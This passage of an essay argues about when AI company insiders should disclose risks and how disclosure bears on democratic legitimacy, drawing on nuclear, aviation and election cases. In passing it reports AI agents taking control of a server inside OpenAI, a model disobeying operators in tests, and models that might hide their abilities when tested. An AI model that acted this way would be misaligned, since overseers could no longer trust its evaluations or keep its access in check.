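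Some admirable people seem to have acted wrongly by the logic of the unilateralist's curse. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed the hopelessness of the American military position in Vietnam, and most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, gives Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler as further examples and argues that people are already too inclined to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting unilaterally may have done more good than harm in the past, though we may also remember its successes better than its failures. A commenter on the forum post makes a better point about Ellsberg, that many of the people who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers exposed. The model behind the curse assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, which is a poor description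 of an executive with a billion dollars of stock.

An engineer who imagines how others would vote on her disclosure should include the people exposed to the risk. Bostrom and his co-authors consider a vote that includes everyone affected, and they note that some people lack the power to act only because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea. Similarly, a poll of AI insiders would leave out everyone who refused to work at an AI company because the work seemed too dangerous.

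The unilateralist's curse applies to blocking information and building AI as well as to releasing information, so companies can't fairly use it only against their employees. If a safety report needs ten approvals and each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a worthwhile report is blocked 40% of the time. If four companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe enough to train, there is a 34% chance that at least one trains it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies with little regulation and a small chance of disaster, and he gives future AI as an example.

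### Panic

Officials who withhold bad news often say that people would panic. But according to *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/Nuclear Incident*, more than fifty years of research has shown that people in emergencies very rarely panic and are much more likely to help each other. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, say that panic requires very particular conditions, such as a closed room, an obvious and immediate threat of death, and an exit that not everyone can reach in time. Most people who hear a warning look for more information and call their relatives.

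Secrecy can cause the disorder it is meant to prevent. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the owner announced that the plant was "cooling according to design", according to a column in Power Magazine. The owner's public relations director later explained that the design allowed for serious accidents. Mileti and Peek report that more than ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to leave, and that 83% of those who left said confusing and conflicting information was one reason.

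After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread because it feared panic. It apologized two months later. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, use this case to show how fear of panic can endanger residents. They reviewed 21 studies and found the same pattern in many kinds of disaster. But thirteen were theoretical, and only one tested whether believing disaster myths, such as the belief that people panic, changes which responses emergency workers prefer. So the evidence that people seldom panic is stronger than the evidence about how much harm the myth does. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, argue that people in power sometimes panic themselves.

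Most of this research is about floods, fires and leaks, where people can do something useful within hours. People warned about extinction from AI have nowhere to evacuate to, and the more likely harm is months of anxiety. That anxiety is a reason to explain what people can do, for example by telling them which laws are under debate, and to avoid frightening them for effect. It would be a weak reason for silence, since adults hear worse news about their own health.

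A public warning about a bank can cause a run, because the last customers to withdraw may lose their money. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. If a developer discovered that its model could empty accounts at a particular bank, announcing this immediately could ruin the bank before anyone attacked it. The developer should tell the bank and its regulators first, and tell the public after the bank has fixed the flaw.

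False alarms are less harmful than people expect if somebody explains them. Mileti and Peek think an explained false alarm can improve later responses, but people learn to ignore a siren that keeps sounding without explanation. A prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years is hard to explain as a false alarm in year three, when it could still come true. Insiders who issue warnings could say beforehand what evidence would show they were wrong.

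### Advertising and arms races

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released progressively larger versions over the following months, and when it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was a reasonable experiment in staged disclosure, and it also brought OpenAI a lot of publicity.

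The suspicion that warnings about AI are advertisements is strongest when they describe a system's power. A car company can sell cars by calling its new engine frighteningly fast, but not by reporting that the brakes failed in 3 of 100 tests. Similarly, investors may like to hear that a model could outwit everyone on Earth, but they are less likely to enjoy hearing that it disobeyed its operators in 6% of tests. The objection therefore counts against vague warnings and in favor of detailed ones. It is also weaker when the speaker gains nothing from the warning. Coxon left his job to issue his, which doesn't prove he was right but makes it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising. A company's motives also don't determine whether its claim is true, and an outside tester with no financial stake in the company can help establish that.

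A more serious worry is that warnings spur rivals to build the dangerous technology themselves. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Similarly, a government that hears an American model can disable power grids may want one of its own.

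But Rotblat acted on a guess about what the Germans were doing, and secrecy makes such guesses worse. Around 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had very few. Accurate information can slow a race as well as speed it up. News that a rival has a powerful model is a reason to hurry, but news that the rival can't control it is a reason for caution, or at least for thinking that the rival has gained less than it seems. Companies already advertise what their models can do, so if they hid the failures, competitors would see only reasons to race.

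### Telling only officials

Perhaps insiders and companies should report AI dangers only to officials, who can check a claim, order a company to act and keep the dangerous details secret. Even if informing officials were enough to make decisions about AI democratic, this arrangement would work only if the officials acted. Other dangerous industries have tried several versions of it.

Security researchers usually keep a software flaw secret only until a deadline. Suppose criminals could exploit a newly announced flaw within three days, but hospitals need thirty to install a repair. Announcing the flaw immediately would leave hospitals exposed for 27 days. Telling the software's maker first could shorten that considerably, but a maker that could keep the flaw secret indefinitely would have less reason to fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally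 gives the maker 90 days before publishing, or seven if criminals are already exploiting the flaw. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details.

Aviation protects people who report hazards while making the hazards public. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and puts the reports in a database that anyone can search. After a crash, government investigators publish a separate report that names the airline.

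Officials who withhold information for security reasons can end up hiding the hazard itself, as happened in the nuclear industry. In March 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee. The leak could have started a nuclear chain reaction and killed a worker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was keeping records about the plant from the public for security reasons, so residents learned of the leak only the next year, after the Commission mentioned it in a report to Congress. Security is a good reason to hide details such as guards' patrol routes, but news of the spill would hardly have helped a thief.

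AI needs a mixture of these arrangements. A dangerous hacking technique should be reported to the maker of the vulnerable software with a deadline for fixing it, as in software security. Engineers who report their own mistakes should be protected as pilots are. California's new law is closer to the nuclear case, because accident reports go to officials and are kept from the public. In 2024 *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* said that developers had only weak obligations to inform governments and none to inform civil society. The new laws have done much more to make developers inform governments than to make them inform civil society.

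### Rules of thumb

| Information | Usual rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and near misses | Tell the victim at once and the public within weeks | Hold back the method while the flaw is open |
| Tests for deception or loss of control | Publish the results, including the bad ones | Keep the test questions secret |
| Dangerous biological or hacking abilities | Publish the fact and the state of the safeguards, and give the details to vetted defenders | Don't name the pathogen or product if the name would show attackers where to look |
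| Weak security at the developer | Publish after repairing it | Tell officials at once if the company won't repair it, and the public if they don't act |
| Internal use and plans | Publish what the system does and who supervises it | Keep designs that competitors could copy |
| Insiders' estimates of the risk | Let people speak freely and give their reasons | Don't reveal a colleague's private opinion without permission |
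| Model designs and code | Keep them secret | Publish any effect on safety, such as a design that hides a model's reasoning |

A company that could decide for itself when an exception applied would claim exceptions too often, so someone outside the company should be able to check its decisions. Anything withheld for security should also have a date on which the company must justify the secrecy again. A flaw in a pump controller may need to stay secret for three months and a recipe for a pathogen may need to stay secret permanently, but few accidents justify more than a few weeks of secrecy.

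If a manager tells an engineer that a result is too dangerous to publish, she can ask who would misuse it and how. A good answer might be that criminals could hack into hospitals before they install a fix. If the manager says only that the public would overreact, he hasn't given a security reason.

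## Whether democratic legitimacy depends on insiders' candor

A manager who hides a test result because the public would overreact is deciding what voters may take into account. According to step 6 of the argument, if people accept AI development without the facts, their acceptance doesn't make it legitimate. But this assumes that a private company needs the public's acceptance, and most don't.

### Legality or legitimacy

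A woman who wants to open a bakery has to pass a health inspection, but she doesn't have to win a public vote. On one view, AI companies are in the same position. They may do whatever the law allows, and citizens who dislike the result can elect people who will change the law. This view protects the freedom to try things without majority approval, which is valuable because majorities have disliked many inventions that turned out well. It also leaves democracy a role, since Congress could halt the training of new models. When it doesn't, one can say that the people's representatives have chosen to let the companies continue.

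However, a legislature that hasn't acted may not have made a choice. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a tiny American company, launched balloons carrying sulfur dioxide from Mexico in the hope of cooling the planet slightly. No law clearly forbade it. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments, complaining that nobody had notified it or obtained its consent. The amount of gas was trivial. But if the company had released enough to disrupt the monsoon, the lack of a Mexican law against it would not have been a reasonable defense.

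Because Congress has debated AI, its inaction looks more like a choice. But it can't have chosen to permit what it didn't know about, such as the agents that took control of a server inside OpenAI in July. So even someone who thinks legality is enough to make a risk legitimate needs companies to be honest with lawmakers.

Lazar defends a more demanding view. He defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He thinks all such power needs justifying, whether a government or a company holds it. It has to serve a good purpose, and the right people have to use it in the right way. These requirements are often easy to meet. For example, if you love someone who doesn't love you back, she has power over you, but whom she loves doesn't need democratic approval. The standards become strict when the stakes are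 high and the powerful govern, which Lazar defines as setting and enforcing an institution's rules.

An AI company governs in this sense when it decides what its chatbot will refuse to discuss with hundreds of millions of people. Training a dangerous model fits the definition less well. A drunk driver has power over pedestrians but doesn't govern them, and nobody objects to drunk driving on the ground that drivers lack a mandate. Still, a company that decides how much risk of extinction everyone will live with is making a kind of decision that governments normally make, as when they limit radiation from a power plant. That decision seems to need more than the legality that is enough for the bakery.

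### What people would have to know

If legitimacy comes from the consent of the governed, they need to know what they are agreeing to. Lazar compares authorizing someone to use power in secret with consenting to an act without knowing what it is. In August 1964 the Johnson administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Congress voted 504 to 2 to authorize the president to take all necessary measures. The second attack almost certainly never happened. The commander at the scene had cabled his doubts within hours, but Congress didn't hear about them before it voted. A vote like that does much less to legitimize a war than one taken with knowledge of the commander's doubts. The theory requires that nobody mislead voters about the facts central to their decision, though it doesn't require voters to know everything.

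The political philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. He also held that on fundamental questions, citizens owe one another reasons that others could accept, and that the factual claims in those reasons should rest on common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. An executive who says "we've seen results that convince us this is safe" hasn't given such a reason, because nobody else can examine the results. Neither has an insider who says that secret results have convinced him everyone will die.

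Rawls's standard is hard to apply to AI because almost every forecast about superintelligence is controversial, including forecasts that it will cure diseases. Applied strictly, the standard excludes most of what either side could argue. Perhaps both sides could use the disagreement itself as a premise, since nobody disputes that informed people disagree about whether the technology could kill everyone. Rawls was also writing about the power of the state, so his theory applies more directly to a government's reasons for permitting AI development than to a company's reasons for pursuing it.

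The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made sincerity part of legitimacy. He thought that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion, in which anyone may question any claim and participants mean what they say. Suppose an engineer tells a public hearing that she is confident in a model and tells her friends that it terrifies her. The hearing then fails Habermas's standard, even if her employer has published every test result. No real hearing fully meets this standard, but it is useful for judging how far a hearing falls short. Habermas also noticed that concerned citizens and dissident professionals usually raised dangers like nuclear power and genetic engineering before governments did.

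Lazar's own requirement, publicity, is that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who hold power have a right to it and use it legitimately. He thinks a state that governed in secret couldn't be legitimate even if it used its power well, partly because nobody could hold it to account. In one of his examples, a town picks 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some trash, he can't prove that he is a constable, and Lazar doubts that he has any authority over you. If a cabinet secretary privately told an AI company to go ahead with a dangerous training run, the company would be in the constable's position.

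According to Lazar, a good explanation also has to produce justified understanding. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory think they understand American politics. A reassuring report that left out failed tests would give voters the same kind of unjustified confidence.

Some philosophers judge democracy only by its results. On this view, information matters only if it improves those results, and voters have no grounds for complaint if a committee of experts meeting in secret would manage AI better than they would. Lazar disagrees because he doesn't think competence gives anyone a right to rule. But a defender of disclosure could accept the focus on results and still argue that voters with bad information make bad decisions.

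### A hundred and one voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how much a small difference in voters' information can matter. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, such as whether AI companies' own controls are preventing break-ins. Each votes independently and has the same probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is the sum of C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 51 to 101, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101.

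If 101 people vote independently and each is 55% likely to be right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If companies hide their worst incidents and this lowers each voter's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. The effect is stronger with more voters: with 1,001, the same drop reduces the majority's chance of being right from about 99.9% to less than 0.1%.

The theorem depends heavily on voters judging independently. If all 101 voters copy their opinion from one company report that is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 55% of the time, and 100 of the votes add no accuracy. This is what went wrong in 1964, when the 504 members of Congress who agreed about the Gulf of Tonkin relied on one account of what happened there. Likewise, if ten Anthropic employees reached their fears together in a group chat, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten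 separate investigations would be.

Real voters don't all have the same chance of being right, and some political questions have no right answer. But the theorem still shows that people who care only about results have a strong reason to want accurate information, though not that the information has to come from insiders.

### Evaluators in place of insiders

Perhaps outside evaluators could supply the facts. Amodei wants some of them to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. If they could see everything, voters wouldn't have to depend on an engineer being brave enough to speak.

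Evaluators who only test finished models would miss a lot. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that people keep discovering new abilities in models for months after release. A model might also notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. He concludes that the tests are largely circular, since they can be trusted only if the model isn't deceptive, which is one of the things they are meant to test. But a failed test still reveals a real problem, so he goes too far when he calls the tests, strictly speaking, useless.

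Evaluators need to see how the company trained the model and to question the people who did it. Even inspectors with legal powers rely on honest answers. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimeter of steel lining to hold back the cooling water. Federal inspectors worked at the plant, but the previous autumn the company had given their agency false information about its inspections of the lid, and the agency had let the reactor keep running for several more weeks. The company later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

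A good system of evaluation can replace engineers' warnings to newspapers, but it still depends on their honesty with the evaluators. Once an inspector has the power to question staff, even an engineer who would never call a reporter can do her part by answering truthfully.

### Telling only elected representatives

Modern democracies rarely ask voters to settle technical questions. Perhaps only legislators need to know the facts, as members of the congressional intelligence committees learn about secret operations.

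The committees' experience is discouraging. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Members of the committees knew, and one of them, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, hinted for years that the public would be angry if it found out. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so publicly. Three months later a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked a court order that proved Clapper's answer was false, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection.

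For years, the members of Congress who knew about the phone records program changed very little, but Congress changed the law within two years of the public learning about it. Oregonians had reelected Senator Wyden in 2010 with no way of knowing how he was handling the issue. Snowden also leaked a great deal about foreign intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans' phone records, and the good that came of his first disclosure doesn't excuse all the others.

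Voters who leave the details to their representatives still need enough information to judge them. A congressional committee could see the full record of an AI model's failed test, while voters learned that the model had failed and what the committee did about it. This arrangement would satisfy Lazar. Congress seems to want more of this information. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to oversee how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Members of both parties in the House have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. It would draw on members' contacts in government, the intelligence community and industry, though the industry contacts will be useful only if their employers let them talk.

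### Voters who don't listen

One vote almost never decides an election, so most people sensibly spend little time studying policy. One could conclude that company disclosures are pointless because hardly anyone will read them.

The jury theorem suggests that apathy among voters does much less damage than a falsehood they have all heard. Suppose that ten of 101 voters have studied the evidence and always get the answer right, while the other 91 know nothing and toss a coin. The random votes mostly cancel out, and the majority is right about 85% of the time. But if a misleading announcement lowers the 91 voters' chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only about 19% of the time, even with the ten experts voting.

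Uninformed voters follow a party or a friend rather than choosing at random, so they may all make the same mistake even if no company misleads them. That makes it more important for those parties and friends to have accurate information. An AI company shouldn't give false reassurances that millions of people will repeat, though it doesn't need to teach voters machine learning.

### Disputes about values

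Two voters could read every document OpenAI has and still disagree about whether new cures are worth a 2% risk of extinction, because no test result can show which of them is right. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) want researchers to separate the study of extinction from its ethics, and to use "deliberative democratic processes" in studying human futures and catastrophe. They think the field relies too much on one set of moral assumptions.

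This objection is correct about disagreements that remain when people know the facts, but the facts determine how much disagreement there is. Suppose the most daring voter would accept a 5% risk of extinction and the most cautious only one in a million. If the risk is 20%, all of them would want to stop, and if it is one in ten million, none of them would object. Differences in their values affect the decision only if the risk is between their two limits. Insiders can't prove exactly how large the risk is, but their evidence could persuade people that it is outside that range. Insiders also know what a company did when safety would have delayed a product, and voters could learn something about the company's values from that.

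AI companies have asked the public about values before. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a set of written principles, and trained a model to follow it. About half of the ideas in it matched those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. That year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI.

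Participants in such projects don't need secret information, because they can say how a chatbot should treat people without knowing how it was built. But Anthropic didn't ask them whether to build more powerful models, how quickly, or at what risk, and they would have needed that information to answer those questions.

Abiri makes a related criticism of the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about what users may post. He thinks such a board can justify how a company applies its rules, but not the company's power to make them. The same is true of a model's constitution, even if the public helped to write it. He wants companies' rules to come from institutions that a society already regards as entitled to make them, and people to be able to challenge the rules before an impartial reviewer who can order a remedy. For a catastrophic risk such as extinction,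 the challenge would have to come before the harm, because no remedy would be possible afterward.

### People with no vote

In 1980 Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power. The Swedish plant at Barsebäck stood about 20 kilometers from Copenhagen, and a bad accident could have been a disaster for Denmark if the wind had blown toward it, but Danes could not vote. Danish governments lobbied against the plant for years. Sweden closed Barsebäck's two reactors in 1999 and 2005.

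According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so the Danes had a grievance. The principle is attractive but very hard to limit, as the political theorist Robert Goodin showed in 2007. We can't tell whom a decision affects until we know what the options are and which one wins, so the safe course is to include everyone whom any possible option might affect. Goodin accepted that, at least in principle, this gives practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. Giving Danes a vote on Stockholm's bus fares would be absurd, but the difficulty disappears when a decision risks human extinction, because it could affect everyone.

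Other theorists would give a say only to people who must obey a decision. American law doesn't bind a farmer in Bolivia, so on this view he has no claim to a vote on it. The rule works well for taxes, which fall mostly on people who can vote on them. It is much less convincing when a decision might kill the farmer, since the risk of being killed by a foreign country's experiment seems at least as good a reason for wanting a say as having to pay its taxes.

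There is also a middle position, in which affected countries are consulted but get no veto. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty that covers most of Europe, requires a country planning a project that could seriously pollute its neighbor to notify the neighbor and give the neighbor's public a chance to comment. An equivalent for AI would require the American government to tell other governments about a dangerous training run beforehand and answer their objections.

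People abroad depend on published information more than Americans do. A senator can demand OpenAI's records, but a Bolivian farmer's government probably can't, and it doesn't see confidential reports sent to an office in California. Australia did better this year because a company admitted to breaking into one of its websites, and because Australia is rich enough for AI companies to send executives to answer questions. If a newspaper publishes an insider's warning, Bolivian diplomats can read it as easily as Americans can, but Bolivians still can't vote in American elections. If the all-affected principle is right, an American decision to accept a risk of extinction isn't fully legitimate for the farmer, no matter how candid insiders have been.

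### Whether anyone has authorized it

Häggström's two conditions for democratic consent, well-informed voters and elections centered on AI risk, were unmet when he wrote in August 2025. That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

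The statement doesn't define "buy-in". If it means only public approval, a company could win it with a good advertising campaign. The statement also requires scientific consensus, which makes this harder because outside scientists would have to see the evidence before they could agree. Companies would also have to show they had this support before proceeding, even if voters hadn't stopped them.

On September 14, President Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report. He was responding to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had called for more government oversight. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was milder when he phoned in to a conference that day. He said "we have to be a little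 bit careful" but that the government wouldn't stop an industry, CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reported.

By calling the danger a hoax, Trump made a claim about what executives and researchers believe, because a hoax is a deliberate deception. He may be right that AI won't take over the world, but insiders are the best witnesses to whether the fear is sincere. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply are good evidence that at least some of it is. An employee who knew that her bosses laughed at their own warnings in private would have just as good a reason to say so publicly. Trump also asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but it counts against the idea that they invented the danger to sell products. A more plausible suspicion is that large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't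 afford to follow.

Seven weeks later Americans elected a new Congress. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" to address AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the poll question as one about data centers and report that 23% called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

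The 56% figure combines people worried about extinction with people worried about their electricity bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported a similar result, but it doesn't confirm NBC's because both networks used the same polling. One firm, SSRS, questioned more than 75,000 voters for NBC, CBS and several other news organizations, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Runaway Healthcare Costs Came Back To Haunt GOP During Midterms* (2026). The large sample kept the margin of error to 0.6 percentage points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), but it doesn't show what people had in mind when they answered.

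Another survey, by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, seems to contradict the exit poll. Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two findings are compatible if voters in the exit poll could call several issues major, while Cygnal's figure counts only the one that mattered most. Buchanan's respondents still named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on. The Center for AI Safety favors regulation and had every reason to claim a victory, but in its newsletter, *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) admit that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, because more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

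The direct votes on AI were about data centers. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. According to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from bans to rules about zoning and approval. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also opposed data centers in their platforms. A data center is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a county can refuse, and people may have voted against data centers to object to AI more broadly. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in Newsweek's webinar that the voters he heard weren't angry about any one thing that AI was doing, but felt that the world was moving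 faster and slipping out of their control.

None of this authorizes companies to build superintelligence. No ballot asked about it, and voters mostly said no on the closest questions. But Americans haven't voted to ban it either, since someone who opposes a data center nearby may have no opinion about extinction. At most, voters told Congress to do something about AI.

The election also fell short of Häggström's conditions. Data centers were central to several campaigns, but the risk of catastrophe was not. Voters knew more than they had in 2025, thanks to Hugging Face, Coxon and the reports on OpenAI's agents, but those reports were incomplete, and Australia released the emails about the Medicare breach only after the vote.

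The 2024 election offers the best argument that Americans have authorized the present course, but the argument is weak. Defenders of the companies can point out that the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI oversight, and that Trump won and revoked it on his return to office. However, few people can have voted on that promise, and in 2024 nobody outside the companies could have known what their models would be doing two years later.

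A democracy can authorize a contested technology. In February 2015 the British House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses DNA from three people to prevent an inherited disease. Before the vote, an independent panel had published several reviews of its safety, and the regulator had consulted the public. Members of Parliament disagreed about the ethics, but they knew what they were voting on. The regulator can also refuse to license the treatment. This was a much smaller decision than one about superintelligence, and Parliament could reverse it.

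Congress could do something similar next year by requiring a license for the most dangerous training runs, after hearing from the people who conduct them. A president who calls the danger a hoax could veto the bill. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.
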